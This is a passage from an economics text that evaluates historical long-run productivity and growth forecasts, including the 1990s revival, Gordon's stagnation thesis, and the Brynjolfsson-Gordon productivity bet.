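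The slowdown was especially puzzling because firms were buying so many computers. Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a mismatch that economists now call the Solow paradox. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) recounts that Paul Krugman thought in 1993 that either computers were less useful than they seemed or their effects had not yet arrived. Krugman leaned towards the first explanation and worried that productivity growth might fall further. Productivity growth nearly doubled from about 1995, and most forecasters didn't notice until the end of the decade.

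### The ten-year forecasts

Since 1992 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has used its Survey of Professional Forecasters to ask economists how fast productivity will grow over the next ten years. Kishor compared their answers with actual productivity growth.

| Date of forecast | Forecast (percent a year) | Actual (percent a year) | Error (percentage points) | Level ratio for output per hour |
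|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5 | 2.1 to 2.7 | −0.6 to −1.2 | 0.94 to 0.89 |
| 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 | +1.2 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | known in 2033 | | |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 | known in 2036 | | |

The forecasts followed recent growth, so they were too low before the boom, rose during it and peaked as it was ending. The same thing may be happening again. Forecasters cut their estimate of productivity growth to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and productivity has grown faster than that since.

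The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) shows the ten-year forecast for productivity growth rising from 1.6 to 1.8 percent in a year, while the forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.1 percent. Together, these forecasts imply that forecasters expect people to work fewer total hours than they expected a year earlier.

### What the forecasters could see in 1997

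The forecasts of the 1990s look more reasonable given the data available at the time. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown only 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years, so a forecast of 1.5 percent was fairly optimistic.

The agency's first estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8 percent. A year later it was 1.9 percent, because a new survey had lowered estimated growth in hours worked by 0.6 points and statisticians had also raised their estimate of output. By 2007 the figure had reached 2.7 percent. Estimates could also be revised down. Edge and colleagues' tables show that the estimate for 1994 fell from 2.2 to 0.5 percent within a year. Anyone looking for a one-point change in the trend had to use yearly figures that could later be revised by more than that.

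Some of the increase came from a new definition of output. Until 1999 the national accounts treated software that firms bought as a running cost, like electricity, so it did not add to GDP. Then they began to count it as investment. This and other changes in method raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1994 and by 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. A 1997 forecast that was exactly right by the measures of the time would look a few tenths of a point too pessimistic today.

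The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for Congress, had the same difficulty. In January 1997 it projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year for the next decade, and by January 2001 it projected 2.7 percent. Between 1999 and 2000 it raised its forecast of GDP growth by half a percentage point, attributing about 0.3 points of that to the revision that added software to GDP.

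### Bad data and slow learning

Better data would have helped, but forecasters would still have missed much of the revival. Edge and colleagues show this with a simple rule for estimating the trend, based on a statistical method called the Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The rule moves the estimate only about a ninth of the way towards each new figure, because most yearly changes in productivity growth are temporary. If the true trend jumped by a full point, the estimate would take nearly six years to rise by half a point. The rule's estimates rose and fell much as the professional forecasts did in both the 1970s and the 1990s, though the forecasters used many different methods.

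Running the rule on two sets of data separates the two errors. With the data available in January 1997, it gives a trend of 1.0 percent. With the data available in 2004, which include later revisions, it gives 1.7 percent for the same date.

| Long-run productivity growth, as estimated in early 1997 | Percent a year |
|---|---|
| Edge and colleagues' rule, data of the time | 1.0 |
| CBO | 1.2 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.4 |
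| Edge and colleagues' rule, revised data | 1.7 |
| Average since 1947, data of the time | about 2.0 |
| Actual growth over the following decade | 2.1 to 2.7 |

Bad data, including the old definition of output, therefore account for 0.7 points of the rule's error, or roughly half. The remaining 0.4 to 1.0 points come from projecting slow past growth into a period when growth was faster.

Reacting faster to new data would have made the forecasts worse. Edge and colleagues also tried a rule that moved about twice as far towards each new figure. It gave trend growth of 0.8 percent in 1997, just before the trend began to look much better, and 3.2 percent in 2004, just before growth fell. A slower rule was closer to the truth both times.

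In 1997, average productivity growth over the whole postwar period would have been an even better forecast. Weighting 2.8 percent for the years to 1973 and 1.1 percent for the years since gives about 2.0 percent, closer to actual growth than the forecasts from either CBO or the professional forecasters. In 2004 the same method would have given about 2.3 percent, only slightly less wrong than the forecasters' 2.5 percent. The long average did well in 1997 because the slowdown turned out to be temporary, which nobody could have been sure of at the time.

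Data errors explain little of the 2004 miss. Statisticians lowered some of their estimates for the boom, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in 2007* (2008) still put productivity growth at 3.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2005. The boom was real, but the forecasters were wrong to expect most of it to last.

### What CBO got right in 2001

In 2001, CBO projected that productivity would grow 2.7 percent a year from 2001 to 2011. Actual growth was close, at roughly 2.5 percent a year, because very fast growth until 2004 made up for much of the later weakness.

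But CBO was right about productivity despite being wrong about several of its expected sources. It expected the flow of services from machines, buildings and software to grow 5.2 percent a year, slightly faster than in the boom of the late 1990s. Instead, Jorgenson and colleagues found that growth in information technology investment fell from 22.2 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 1.7 percent in 2000–2005. CBO also expected hours worked to grow 1.1 percent a year, but they fell slightly in the first five years.

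The error in hours contributed more to the error in the GDP forecasts than any error in productivity did. For the decade to 2010, CBO projected GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year, and private forecasters projected 3.3 percent. Actual growth was about 1.8 percent, partly because of the deep recession of 2007–9. The budget forecasts that relied on these figures were also badly wrong. In 1997 CBO projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and in 2001 it projected a surplus of $573 billion for the same year. The government ran a deficit of about $160 billion, after tax cuts and wars that the 2001 projection did not include.

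Jorgenson and colleagues traced in a 2007 paper how economists had missed the revival, but they then missed its end. They projected productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade, with an optimistic case of 3.0 and a pessimistic case of 1.4, and saw little evidence that growth would return to the slow pace of the 1970s and 1980s. Other projections they collected averaged 2.4 percent. But growth since 2005 had already slowed to about half its earlier rate of 2.8 percent, very close to their pessimistic case. They had based that case on the years from 1973 to 1995, so their range was useful even though their central forecast was wrong.

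### Why computers took so long to matter

Arithmetic explains part of the Solow paradox. In growth accounting, a type of capital adds to growth by its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. Computers made up less than 1 percent of the cost of all inputs in the 1980s. If their share was 0.8 percent and the stock of computers grew 25 percent a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. That is about what the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found for 1980 to 1992, when output grew 2.27 percent a year. Computers could be widely used and still be too small a share of inputs to raise growth much.

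This explains why the early effect was small, but many economists think the gains also came late. Computing is a general-purpose technology, so firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and change how they deal with suppliers before they benefit much from it. In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) call the resulting pattern in the statistics a "productivity J-curve", an idea that Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock developed with Chad Syverson.

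Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes goods worth $10 million a year, then takes five workers off production to redesign its ordering system. Output falls to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops 5 percent, because statisticians do not count the valuable work of the redesign as output. When the five return to their old jobs, the new system lets the firm make $10.8 million of goods. Statisticians therefore understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterward, when measured productivity jumps nearly 14 percent although the real improvement on the starting point is 8 percent.

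Some good evidence supports this account. Studies of individual firms found that those gaining most from information technology had usually also spent heavily on reorganisation and skills. Software was a large investment that went uncounted until 1999, and counting it raised measured growth in the years when computers seemed to have no effect. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and colleagues also found that industries' total factor productivity growth was related to their earlier investment in information technology, as a delay would imply.

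The timing of the boom gives more mixed support. Jorgenson and colleagues estimated that making and using information technology accounted for nearly 80 percent of the increase in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 1995–2000, but only 24 percent of the increase between 1973–95 and 2000–2005. The later gains came as spending on computers slumped, and they could be a delayed benefit of reorganisation in the 1990s. They could also be partly temporary, since firms had cut hours after the 2001 recession and so had more equipment for each hour worked. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Sichel found that intangible investment, broadly measured, was large but did not explain why growth sped up after 1995.

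The other explanation is that productivity was growing all along and the statistics did not capture it. Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found in 1996 that measured growth was slowest in unincorporated businesses outside farming, where output is hardest to measure. The question was still open in 1998, when Carlson and Schweitzer's *Productivity Measures and the “New Economy”* described a large body of research on how much of the slowdown since 1973 came from measurement problems.

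Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse, since a constant error affects the level of output but not its growth. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon found in 1988 that growing errors explained only a small part of the slowdown. Later revisions fit that conclusion reasonably well. In the figures available in 1997, productivity growth fell by about 1.7 points after 1973. In the figures CBO used in 2001, it fell by about 1.2 points, from 2.7 to about 1.5 percent, so better measurement removed less than a third of the slowdown.

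Economists had the same argument again after 2005. Free search engines, maps and encyclopedias give people a lot of value that GDP leaves out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this explains a meaningful part of the missing growth, but not most of it, because earlier statistics also left out much of the value of radio, television and antibiotics.

The delay explanation seems the better one for the 1990s, but it is much harder to use for forecasting. It does not predict how long the wait will be, and it fits a long run of poor growth as well as a short one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that it is hard to disprove a claim that today's young technologies will matter in a few decades. They were optimistic in 2020 but gave no date or growth rate. US productivity growth has picked up since, which is encouraging for their view but does not show that uncounted investment was the reason.

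### The optimists

The people who forecast best in the mid-1990s distrusted the official figures. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 1996 that advances in computing and telecommunications would raise productivity in the next century and "quite possibly" before then. *Productivity measurement and monetary policymaking during the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) describes how some Federal Reserve policymakers feared that the economy was overheating, while Greenspan argued that productivity was rising much faster than the data showed.

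Much of the early evidence for Greenspan's view was anecdotal and came from firms that were producing more with the same staff. In *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, Anderson and Kliesen (2012) found that he came to mistrust both the data and the forecasts before the revisions appeared. Inflation was also easing even as unemployment fell to its lowest level in thirty years, which is easier to understand if firms' unit costs were growing more slowly than the productivity figures implied. Greenspan was right about the direction and the timing, and he reached his view about three years before most professional forecasters did.

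Magazine writers made larger claims. *Business Week* announced a "new economy" in 1997 and called information technology a "transcendent technology", and the writer Kevin Kelly predicted a "tectonic upheaval" the following year. They were right that something had changed, but they gave few numbers, and their claims suggested a lasting transformation rather than a boom of about ten years. Investors who believed them lost heavily when the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002.

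By then "new economy" had become a joke, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The 1990's acceleration in labor productivity* (2006), even though productivity was growing faster than at any time during the boom. That dismissal was premature, and so was the confidence that later returned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if productivity had kept growing after 2005 at its 1995 to 2004 pace, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019. A forecast that assumed the earlier pace would continue for those 15 years would have overestimated output by about a fifth.

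## Cowen and Gordon on the end of fast growth

When productivity growth fell after 2004, most forecasters expected it to recover. Two American economists argued that slow growth had been normal since the early 1970s and that the boom before 2004 was an exception. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University made this case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) and thought the slow period would end eventually. Robert Gordon made it in a series of papers starting in 2012 and in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), and forecast slow growth until 2040. Gordon gave separate growth rates for productivity, output per person and ordinary people's incomes, so we can score his forecasts in more detail than Keynes's or Hansen's.

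### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Cowen argued that the United States had grown fast by using up three easy gains, which he called low-hanging fruit. Settlers had taken cheap, fertile land. Industry had spent decades exploiting the great inventions of the late nineteenth century. The country had also educated millions of bright children whose parents had never had the chance to go to school. The share of young people who finished high school rose from less than 10 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent by 1970, and a rise that large cannot happen again.

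Cowen's main evidence was that the median family's income had grown slowly since 1973. He also distrusted official growth figures, because statisticians value much of what governments, schools and hospitals do at cost. Extra spending therefore counts as extra output even if pupils and patients gain little from it. He saw the internet as the great exception to the lack of new inventions, but one that gave people free entertainment and information without producing much revenue or many jobs.

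Cowen promised in the subtitle of *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America "will (eventually) feel better". He was hopeful partly because China and India had a growing number of scientists and the internet might start to earn more money. He gave no date for the recovery, so we can't score the forecast's timing. In *Average Is Over* (2013), he predicted that intelligent machines would bring new wealth, mostly to the 10 or 15 percent of people who worked well with them. By the end of 2020 he was writing that the stagnation might be over, and pointed to the new mRNA vaccines. He has since suggested that AI might add about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which he considers a lot.

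Productivity growth has picked up, as Cowen expected. But median household income started growing well before that. According to the Census Bureau, it rose about 14 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2019, when productivity growth was still modest and no new technology had transformed the economy. Falling unemployment probably raised ordinary incomes more in those years than any new source of easy gains did.

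### Gordon's special century

Gordon starts from the premise that growth is not normal. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon 2021) cites research showing that British income per person grew by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1270 and 1700. Fast growth came later, and he attributes most of it to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century. Within a few months in 1879, Thomas Edison made a working electric light and Karl Benz made a reliable internal combustion engine. Between 1890 and 1930, city homes gained electricity, gas, telephones, running water and sewers. By 1929 there were 89 motor vehicles for every 100 American households, up from almost none in 1900.

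Gordon argues in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) that these gains could happen only once, because "something cannot be more than 100 percent of itself." Once every city home has running water, there are none left to connect. Heating and air conditioning can keep indoor temperatures nearly the same in summer and winter, but after that there is little difference left to remove.

In Gordon's view, computers changed a narrower part of life. They transformed communication, entertainment and information handling, but did much less for food, clothing, housing or transport. Offices went from electric typewriters in 1970 to networked computers with flat screens by 2005, and he says their equipment and productivity hardly changed after that.

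His evidence is the growth of output per hour in the whole economy, including government. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, a summary of his book, Gordon (2016) writes that this growth averaged 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the decades before or after. Education and extra capital contributed about the same amount in all three periods. The difference came from TFP growth, which was almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as in the other two periods.

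These figures also pose a problem for Gordon, because productivity grew slowly from 1890 to 1920 even though the electric light and the petrol engine already existed. If the great inventions took forty years to raise measured productivity growth, computers might have been taking just as long. Gordon answers that computers have already had their effect on productivity, in the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

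### The headwinds

The second half of the argument is that forces Gordon calls headwinds slow the growth of living standards however inventive people are. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) named six: demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. The paper caused an uproar, mostly over his doubts about innovation. In 2014 he rebuilt the case around four headwinds and said his forecast required only that innovation continue at its pace since 1972.

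Demography was reducing hours worked per person, because people born in the baby boom of 1946 to 1964 were retiring. Younger adults were also leaving the workforce. Hours per person had fallen by about 0.1 percent a year from 1891 to 2007. Gordon assumed they would fall by 0.4 percent a year, subtracting 0.3 percentage points from annual growth. This was cautious at the time, since the trends of 1996 to 2013 pointed to a fall of 0.6 percent a year.

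Education had added about 0.35 points a year to productivity growth for most of the twentieth century. By 2014 the United States had fallen to 16th among developed countries for the share of young adults with a four-year degree, and students owed $1 trillion. Dale Jorgenson of Harvard estimated that the slowdown in schooling would lower growth by 0.27 points a year. Gordon rounded this down to 0.2.

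The third headwind is inequality. Between 1993 and 2012, the incomes of the bottom 99 percent grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than the average, and Gordon assumed this would continue. The fourth headwind is government debt, which will eventually force governments to raise taxes or cut benefits. He subtracted 0.2 points for it, a figure he called "admittedly arbitrary".

He put no number on the other two, because globalisation was hard to separate from inequality and the environmental cost looked small. William Nordhaus had estimated that 3 degrees of warming over 70 years would lower world GDP per person by about 2.5 percent, or less than 0.04 percentage points a year.

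The calculation starts from past growth in GDP per person and takes off each item in turn:

| Gordon's 2014 subtraction | Points | Growth left (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 1891–2007 | | 2.0 |
| Slower innovation since 1972 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Demography | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Education | −0.2 | 0.9 (GDP per person) |
| Inequality | −0.5 | 0.4 (income of the bottom 99 percent) |
| Debt | −0.2 | 0.2 (the same group's income after taxes and benefits) |

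People often quote the last figure as Gordon's growth forecast, but he forecast that average income would grow 0.9 percent a year. These rates were for the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

The 2016 book covers 2015 to 2040 and uses slightly different steps. Gordon started with average productivity growth from 1970 to 1994 and from 2004 to 2015, which was 1.38 percent a year, and subtracted 0.18 points for education to get 1.20 percent for output per hour. Subtracting 0.4 points for fewer hours gave 0.80 percent for output per person, and subtracting another 0.4 for inequality gave 0.40 percent for median income per person. Subtracting 0.1 point for higher taxes or lower benefits left 0.30 percent for median income after tax.

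Gordon's most debatable choice was to leave out 1994 to 2004, when productivity grew 2.26 percent a year, because he thought the switch from paper to computers could not happen again. Including those years would have raised his forecast from 1.2 to about 1.4 percent. Other economists were almost as pessimistic. Fernald (2016), at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also expected GDP per person to grow by well under 1 percent a year, though he said another burst of productivity growth from information technology could make his forecast too low.

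### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for slowing innovation came after Gordon's first papers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields and medicine has also become less productive. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has fallen, so research productivity is about 41 times lower, having halved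 roughly every 13 years.

Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, cites the fall in research productivity in support of his forecast, but it supports him only in part. Research productivity was already falling during the fast growth of the 1940s to 1960s, so the decline cannot by itself explain why growth slowed around 1970. Growth can also stay steady despite the decline, as long as research effort doubles every 13 years. That would be very expensive if people had to do all the research, which is a good reason to doubt that past growth will simply continue. Gordon gives a different reason, that the best inventions could happen only once.

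### Replies from Mokyr and Brynjolfsson

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who is Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks nobody can forecast inventions because new tools lead to discoveries that people could not have imagined without them. Louis Pasteur could not have worked out that germs cause disease without the better microscopes of the 1820s. Scientists now have DNA sequencing and powerful computers, and can instantly search what others have written, so Mokyr expects more discoveries.

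Gordon replied by citing forecasts that came true. In 1863 the novelist Jules Verne described a Paris of 1960 with petrol-driven cars and elevated trains. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals and photographs sent by telegraph from China. Visitors to the New York World's Fair of 1939–40 saw motorways, television and modern kitchens. Gordon argued that if people could foresee these inventions, we can judge the ones expected today, which he considered less impressive.

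These examples are weak evidence because Gordon picked ones that came true. The same magazine article also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. He concedes that the World's Fair missed the computer, the most important invention of the following decades. A list of foreseeable inventions tends to leave out the ones that would prove him wrong.

In *The Future of Economic Growth*, Gordon (2015) grouped AI with small robots and 3-D printing, and mostly discussed physical work, such as stocking shelves and carrying a parcel to the right door. He was probably right that robots would be slow to take over those jobs. But he said very little about software that could write, program or analyse, which is where AI has since advanced fastest.

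Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and his colleague Andrew McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that computing would soon speed up growth, because the power of chips grows exponentially and people can combine digital inventions in endless new ways. Gordon answered that the price of computing was no longer falling as fast. The quality-adjusted price of information technology equipment was falling 15 percent a year in 1998 but barely fell in 2012. He also complained that optimists gave no dates or numbers.

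Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) set out the optimists' case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They considered four reasons why productivity growth might be slow while AI improved quickly: the hopes for AI were false, the statistics missed the gains, a few firms were capturing the gains at others' expense, or businesses needed time to adapt. They thought this last reason explained the most. They also found that productivity growth in one decade was a very poor guide to growth in the next. This weakens Gordon's method of projecting growth from the years since 1970, but it gives no reason to expect a boom either.

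### Gordon's forecasts against the data

Gordon's productivity forecast covers the whole economy, while the figures in the news cover private nonfarm business. Nonfarm business productivity usually grows faster, because statisticians assume little or no productivity growth in much of government and the non-profit sector. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76 percent of GDP. If the rest of the economy adds nothing to productivity growth, Gordon's 1.2 percent equals roughly 1.6 percent for nonfarm business (1.2 / 0.76).

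The table compares this with yearly growth. The productivity figures for 2018 to 2021 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*, the 2022 figure from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and the later ones from the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth in GDP per person is approximate, to the nearest whole percentage point.

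| Year | Output per hour, nonfarm business (percent) | Real GDP per person (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| *Gordon's forecast, 2015–2040* | *about 1.6* | *0.8* |
| 2016 | about 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | about 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | −3 |
| 2021 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 2022 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 2 |

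Gordon's productivity forecast looked good, or even slightly high, for its first three years. The pandemic then distorted the figures. Average output per hour rose in 2020 because restaurants and hotels laid off millions of people in low-productivity jobs, and it fell in 2022 after those jobs came back. Productivity has grown faster than he forecast every year since. GDP per person has exceeded his forecast every year except 2020.

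The averages are more informative, and they depend heavily on the starting year. The whole-economy productivity figures below are estimates that use the 76 percent share.

| Measure (percent a year) | 2014 forecast, from 2007 | Actual, 2007–2025 | 2016 forecast, 2015–2040 | Actual, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, whole economy | 1.3 | about 1.4 | 1.2 | about 1.4 |
| Real GDP per person | 0.9 | about 1.3 | 0.8 | about 1.7 |
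| Income of ordinary people | 0.4 | about 0.7 | 0.4 | about 1.5 |

The 2014 forecast for ordinary people covers the bottom 99 percent, and the 2016 one covers the median person. The actual figures are for the median household and end in 2024, so they are only roughly comparable to the forecasts.

Gordon's forecast that GDP per person would grow 0.9 percent a year from 2007 to 2032 has so far been more accurate than the extrapolation baseline. It has been about 0.4 percentage points a year too low, while the baseline of 2 percent would have been 0.7 points too high. But when he wrote, the financial crisis and five or six weak years had already happened, and in 2013 GDP per person was only 1.1 percent above its 2007 level. By 2025 it had already reached about the level his forecast implied for 2032.

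The 2016 forecast, which had no such head start, has done much worse than the baseline. It underestimates growth in GDP per person by about 0.9 percentage points a year, and its level ratio for 2025 is 0.91. For the forecast to come true, GDP per person would have to grow only about 0.2 percent a year from now until 2040. Some of the error, but not most of it, arises because Gordon was forecasting what the economy could produce at full employment, and in 2015 the economy was still recovering.

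Productivity accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 0.9-point error. The rest comes from hours worked per person, which Gordon expected to fall by 0.4 percent a year but which rose slightly. The baby boomers did retire, but unemployment fell, a larger share of people aged 25 to 54 took jobs, and immigration was high for several years. Gordon had called the headwinds "uncontroversial", and his critics concentrated on innovation, but his demographic forecast has so far been less accurate than his much-disputed view of technology.

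The other headwinds have also been weaker than he expected. Better education and experience still added 0.4 points to business productivity growth in 2025, about as much as education did in the twentieth century. The debt has grown, but Congress has cut taxes rather than raised them, so the debt headwind has not arrived. Inequality is the hardest to judge. The median household's income hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, much as Gordon predicted, but the 2019 figure is probably too high because the pandemic disrupted the survey.

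### Other rich countries

Gordon's forecast for American growth fits other rich countries better than it fits the United States. National accounts show that from 2015 to 2024, GDP per person grew about 1.3 percent a year in Italy, between 0.5 and 0.8 percent in France, Japan, Britain and Germany, and about 0.2 percent in Canada. The average for the six is about 0.7 percent, close to the 0.8 percent he forecast for the United States.

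This is not quite a success for his theory. Gordon thought that the headwinds might matter less in some other countries, and he worried that some of them would overtake the United States by 2040. Instead the American lead has grown, which Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute partly to American public and private research. Europe also suffered an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Canada's population grew unusually fast. These causes are not on Gordon's list. Still, someone who had applied his numbers for the United States to the whole rich world in 2016 would have been right about most countries, though not about the United States itself.

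### The bet

Gordon's complaint that optimists avoided numbers no longer applies to Brynjolfsson, who has a $400 bet with him on Long Bets, a website that records public wagers. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. He expected AI to raise growth after a slow start. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, according to McAfee (2026) in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

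Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December 2026 that productivity had grown 2.3 percent a year since the last quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent.

We can calculate how slow growth must now be for Gordon to win. The productivity index, which is set at 100 for 2017, stood at 105.1 in the last quarter of 2019. Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent would take it to:

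105.1 × 1.018¹⁰ = 125.6

It had already reached about 122.4 in the third quarter of 2026. Thirteen quarters remain, or 3.25 years, so the break-even rate is:

(125.6 / 122.4)^(1 / 3.25) − 1 = 0.8 percent a year

If growth averages less than that until the end of 2029, Gordon wins. The terms leave some doubt about the starting point. If the judges measure from the slightly lower level in the first quarter of 2020, the break-even rate drops to about 0.55 percent.

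Growth that slow would be unusual, but it has happened recently. Productivity grew less than 0.7 percent a year from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2023, which is also thirteen quarters. That stretch began just after a sudden jump, and the current one may have too. Revisions could also change the break-even rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent, which implied a break-even rate of 0.9 percent. If a later revision lowered the index by 1 percent, the break-even rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

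In August 2026, fourteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. Since then, an annual revision has raised the figures for 2024 and 2025, and the third quarter was strong, so his chances now look considerably better.

### What a lost bet would mean

Gordon could lose the bet and still be nearly right about productivity. Growth of 1.8 percent in nonfarm business corresponds to about 1.4 percent in the whole economy, only 0.2 points above his forecast. A narrow loss would be weak evidence against a forecast that runs to 2040.

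Gordon's theory also allows for temporary booms, so he could call a strong 2020s another boom like that of 1996 to 2004. More than a third of the rise in productivity since the end of 2019 came in the first three quarters of 2020, when the pandemic was changing who was at work. Economists dispute whether AI caused much of the rest. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Gordon said that AI would raise productivity but was "not going to be a revolution", and that he would be happy to be wrong.

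Even the current pace of growth is well below that of the special century. The 2.3 percent rate in nonfarm business is equivalent to roughly 1.7 percent for the whole economy, compared with the 2.36 percent that Gordon reports for 1891 to 1972. Gordon could lose the bet and still be right that the inventions of the late nineteenth century did more for growth than computers have.

A decade of productivity growth at 2 percent or more would make Gordon's forecast harder to defend. He wrote in 2016 that another revival like the one of 1996 to 2004 was unlikely, and such a decade would come close to being one. If nonfarm productivity growth averages about 2.1 percent in the 2020s, whole-economy productivity growth would have to fall to about 0.9 percent a year in the 2030s for his forecast of 1.2 percent to come true. That would be slower than in any of the four periods into which he divided American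 productivity growth since 1891.

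## How long-run growth forecasts perform in bulk

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to how accurate economists usually are. Mostly in the past decade or so, economists have studied a few larger collections that include forgotten forecasts. They have also run experiments on historical data, forecasting as if from 1918 and checking the results against the next century.

### Ten-year forecasts for Japan

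In February 2006 and 2007, Japan's economy ministry sent a questionnaire to about 3,000 members of the Japanese Economic Association and about 100 forecasters at private institutes. It asked how fast Japan would grow over the next 10 and 30 years, and received 608 answers, mostly from university staff. Morikawa (2019), in *Uncertainty in Long-Term Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared the ten-year forecasts with actual growth.

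On average, the economists expected real GDP to grow about 1.7 percent a year, but it grew about 0.4 percent a year. After ten years, forecast GDP was about 14 percent higher than actual GDP. Very few of the forecasts were too low.

The questionnaire had told respondents to assume no huge shocks, and the global financial crisis was one. When Morikawa excludes fiscal years 2008 and 2009, average growth rises to 1.2 percent, but the forecasts are still 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points too high. Even this comparison favors the forecasters, because it leaves out the slump but includes the 2010 rebound.

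Most of the forecasters could have done better by copying the ten-year growth figure from the questionnaire, which listed average growth of 1.1 percent a year over the previous ten years and 2.2 percent over the previous twenty. The average forecast was about halfway between the two. The ten-year figure was only 0.7 points too high, and almost exactly right if the crisis years are excluded. The twenty-year figure was less accurate than the average forecast, so how well the extrapolation baseline performs again depends heavily on the period chosen.

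The economists did better on total factor productivity (TFP), which they overestimated by about half a point, so the other 0.8 points of the GDP error must have come from labour and capital. Similarly, Gordon's and the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts for the United States suffered more from errors about hours worked than from errors about productivity.

Expertise did not help much. Specialists in macroeconomics or growth were about 0.2 points more optimistic than other economists, and forecasters at private institutes were 0.2 to 0.3 points more optimistic than the association's members. The Japanese government's 2006 forecast of 2.2 percent annual growth was 0.9 points too high even excluding the crisis years, according to Morikawa's *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*

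All 608 forecasts were for one country and two nearly identical decades, so in effect they were checked against a single outcome. They are good evidence that economists tend to make the same mistake at the same time, but weak evidence about how large the mistake usually is.

### Official and consensus forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes five-year growth forecasts for nearly every country. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, compared these forecasts with outcomes for 188 countries and found that they were more optimistic at longer horizons. On average, forecasts were too high by 0.06 percentage points for the current year, 0.2 points one year ahead, 0.3 points two years ahead and about 0.34 points three to five years ahead. These averages exclude forecasts made from 2008 onward but include some earlier forecasts that covered the financial crisis.

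Ho and Mauro also examined 308 twenty-year projections for 70 countries, which IMF and World Bank staff had made from 2006 onward to judge whether governments could repay their debts. It was too early to compare these with outcomes. Instead, they compared the projections with a rule like Pritchett and Summers's for regression to the mean, estimated from countries' growth since 1950. For the next ten years, the rule and the typical staff projection were:

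rule: growth = 1.26 + 0.31 × growth in the past decade

staff: growth = 2.2 + 0.37 × growth in the past decade

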